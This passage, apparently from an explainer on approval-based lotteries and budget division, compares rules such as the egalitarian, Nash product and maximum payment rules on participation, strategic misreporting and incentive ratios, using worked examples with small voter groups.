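This condition determines the lottery in the running example. Voters 1, 3 and 4 all approve a, so their utilities must total at least 3 × 3/5 = 9/5. Voters 2 and 5 both approve b, so theirs must total at least 4/5. If s is the combined probability of c and d, these requirements become 3p(a) + s ≥ 9/5 and 2p(b) + s ≥ 4/5. Together they give p(a) + p(b) ≥ 1 − 5s/6. But p(a) + p(b) equals 1 − s, so s must be zero, which leaves 3/5 for a and 2/5 for b.

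### What two voters gain

The table compares five rules on the same ballots. One is the egalitarian rule, which makes the smallest utility as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. The last two columns show a voter's chance of getting an alternative she approves of, first if she stays at home and then if she votes.

| Rule | Lottery | Efficient here? | Voter 2 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
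| Utilitarian | a: 1 | Yes | 0, 0 | 1/4, 1 |
| Random serial dictatorship | a: 7/15; b: 1/5; c, d: 1/6 each | No | 0, 11/30 | 1/4, 7/15 |
| Conditional utilitarian | a: 3/5; b: 1/5; c, d: 1/10 each | No | 0, 3/10 | 1/4, 3/5 |
| Egalitarian | a, b: 1/2 each | Yes | 0, 1/2 | at most 1/2, 1/2 |
| Nash product | a: 3/5; b: 2/5 | Yes | 0, 2/5 | at most 1/2, 3/5 |

Under the egalitarian rule, voting never makes a voter worse off, but it may not make them better off. If someone with the same preferences already votes, another identical ballot changes nobody's utility. For example, if 99 voters approve only a and one voter approves only b, a and b are each chosen with probability 1/2.

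Voters can gain by lying under both the egalitarian and the Nash product rule. Suppose voter 1, who approves a and c, claims to approve only c. Both rules then choose a and c with probability 1/3 each, and b and d with probability 1/6 each. The probability that an alternative she truly approves is chosen rises to 2/3, from 1/2 under the egalitarian rule and 3/5 under the Nash product rule. She can safely drop a because voters 3 and 4 still support it.

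A group can deter such lies if it can exclude people from what they claim to dislike. For example, a club could bar members from meetings they said they couldn't attend. Voter 1 would then benefit only from c, with probability 1/3, and would do better to be honest. Aziz and colleagues proved that exclusion removes every profitable lie under the egalitarian rule. Under the Nash product rule, lying can still pay off, but the gain is tiny in the example they found by computer. There, one of 36 voters likes only a and raises its chance from 41.6% to 41.8% by also approving b. They left open whether any efficient rule can both reward every voter for turning up and, with exclusion, give nobody a reason to lie.

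### Dividing a budget

The probabilities can also be read as shares of a budget, which the voters may have contributed themselves. Brandt and colleagues consider customers whose purchases generate donations to charity. If one customer approves charities a and b and another approves b and c, both are happier when the two donations go to b than when one goes to a and the other to c.

Donors need a stronger reason to take part than voters do, because they could spend the money on their own. Suppose each person in the running example has $100. Without voter 2, the Nash product rule allocates nothing to b or d. If she gives her $100 to b herself, her causes get $100, but if she joins the pool, b gets $200. Under both the Nash product rule and the conditional utilitarian rule, joining the pool is always at least as good for a donor as giving separately.

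The exact Nash shares can be hard to calculate, but Brandl and colleagues describe a simple procedure that converges to them. It starts with equal shares for all projects. In each round, every voter divides her part of the budget among her approved projects in proportion to their current shares, and the totals become the new shares. In the example, a's share rises from 25% to 40% after one round and about 47% after two, and it converges to 60%.

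More awkwardly, a project can lose money by gaining a supporter. In an example with nine voters and four projects, one project's share falls from 66.7% to 65.8%. Brandl and colleagues found no large effects of this kind. They proposed another efficient rule that avoids this problem. It gradually increases the weights of voters whose projects have not yet received money, but a voter can lose by turning up. The smallest example they knew of has 45 voters and five projects, so such losses may be rare in small groups. In 2021 they knew of no efficient rule that never penalizes a project for gaining support and never makes a donor regret joining the pool.

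Some lies must benefit voters under efficient rules, so recent work studies how much voters can gain. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, use the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which a lie can multiply a voter's utility. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. They prove that the Nash product rule has a ratio of 2, so no lie can more than double a voter's utility. In the running example, voter 1's lie multiplies her utility by only 10/9. The bound of 2 also holds for a much broader class of utility functions, including those with diminishing returns. No rule that satisfies average fair share can have a ratio below 2.

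Other rules do far worse in the extreme case. Under the maximum payment rule, the most approved project receives the full shares of all its supporters, who then drop out, and the process repeats with the remaining voters. In 2025 Aziz, Lederer and others had shown that this rule comes within a factor of two of average fair share. But suppose 20 voters have these ballots, and ties go to a before the others:

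- seven voters: {a}
- three voters: {a, b}
- eight voters: {b, c}
- two voters: {c}

Project b has 11 supporters and gets 55% of the budget. The seven voters who approve only a then give it 35%, and the last two voters give c 10%. If one of those two also claims to approve a, then a ties with b and is chosen first. The eight voters who approve both b and c are still available, and they and the other of the last two voters give c 45%, which multiplies the lying voter's utility by 4.5. This factor can grow in proportion to the number of voters. The same is true of the weight-adjusting rule of Brandl and colleagues, while for the egalitarian rule the factor grows with the number of projects.

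In simulations by Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, some voter could gain by lying under the Nash product rule for almost every set of ballots, but the gains were never substantial. Lies under the egalitarian and maximum payment rules were much more profitable. The weight-adjusting rule did much better on average than its worst case suggests. For a group that wants an efficient division and a high turnout, the Nash product rule therefore firmly limits how much a voter can gain by lying, though one who knows the other ballots can usually gain a little this way.
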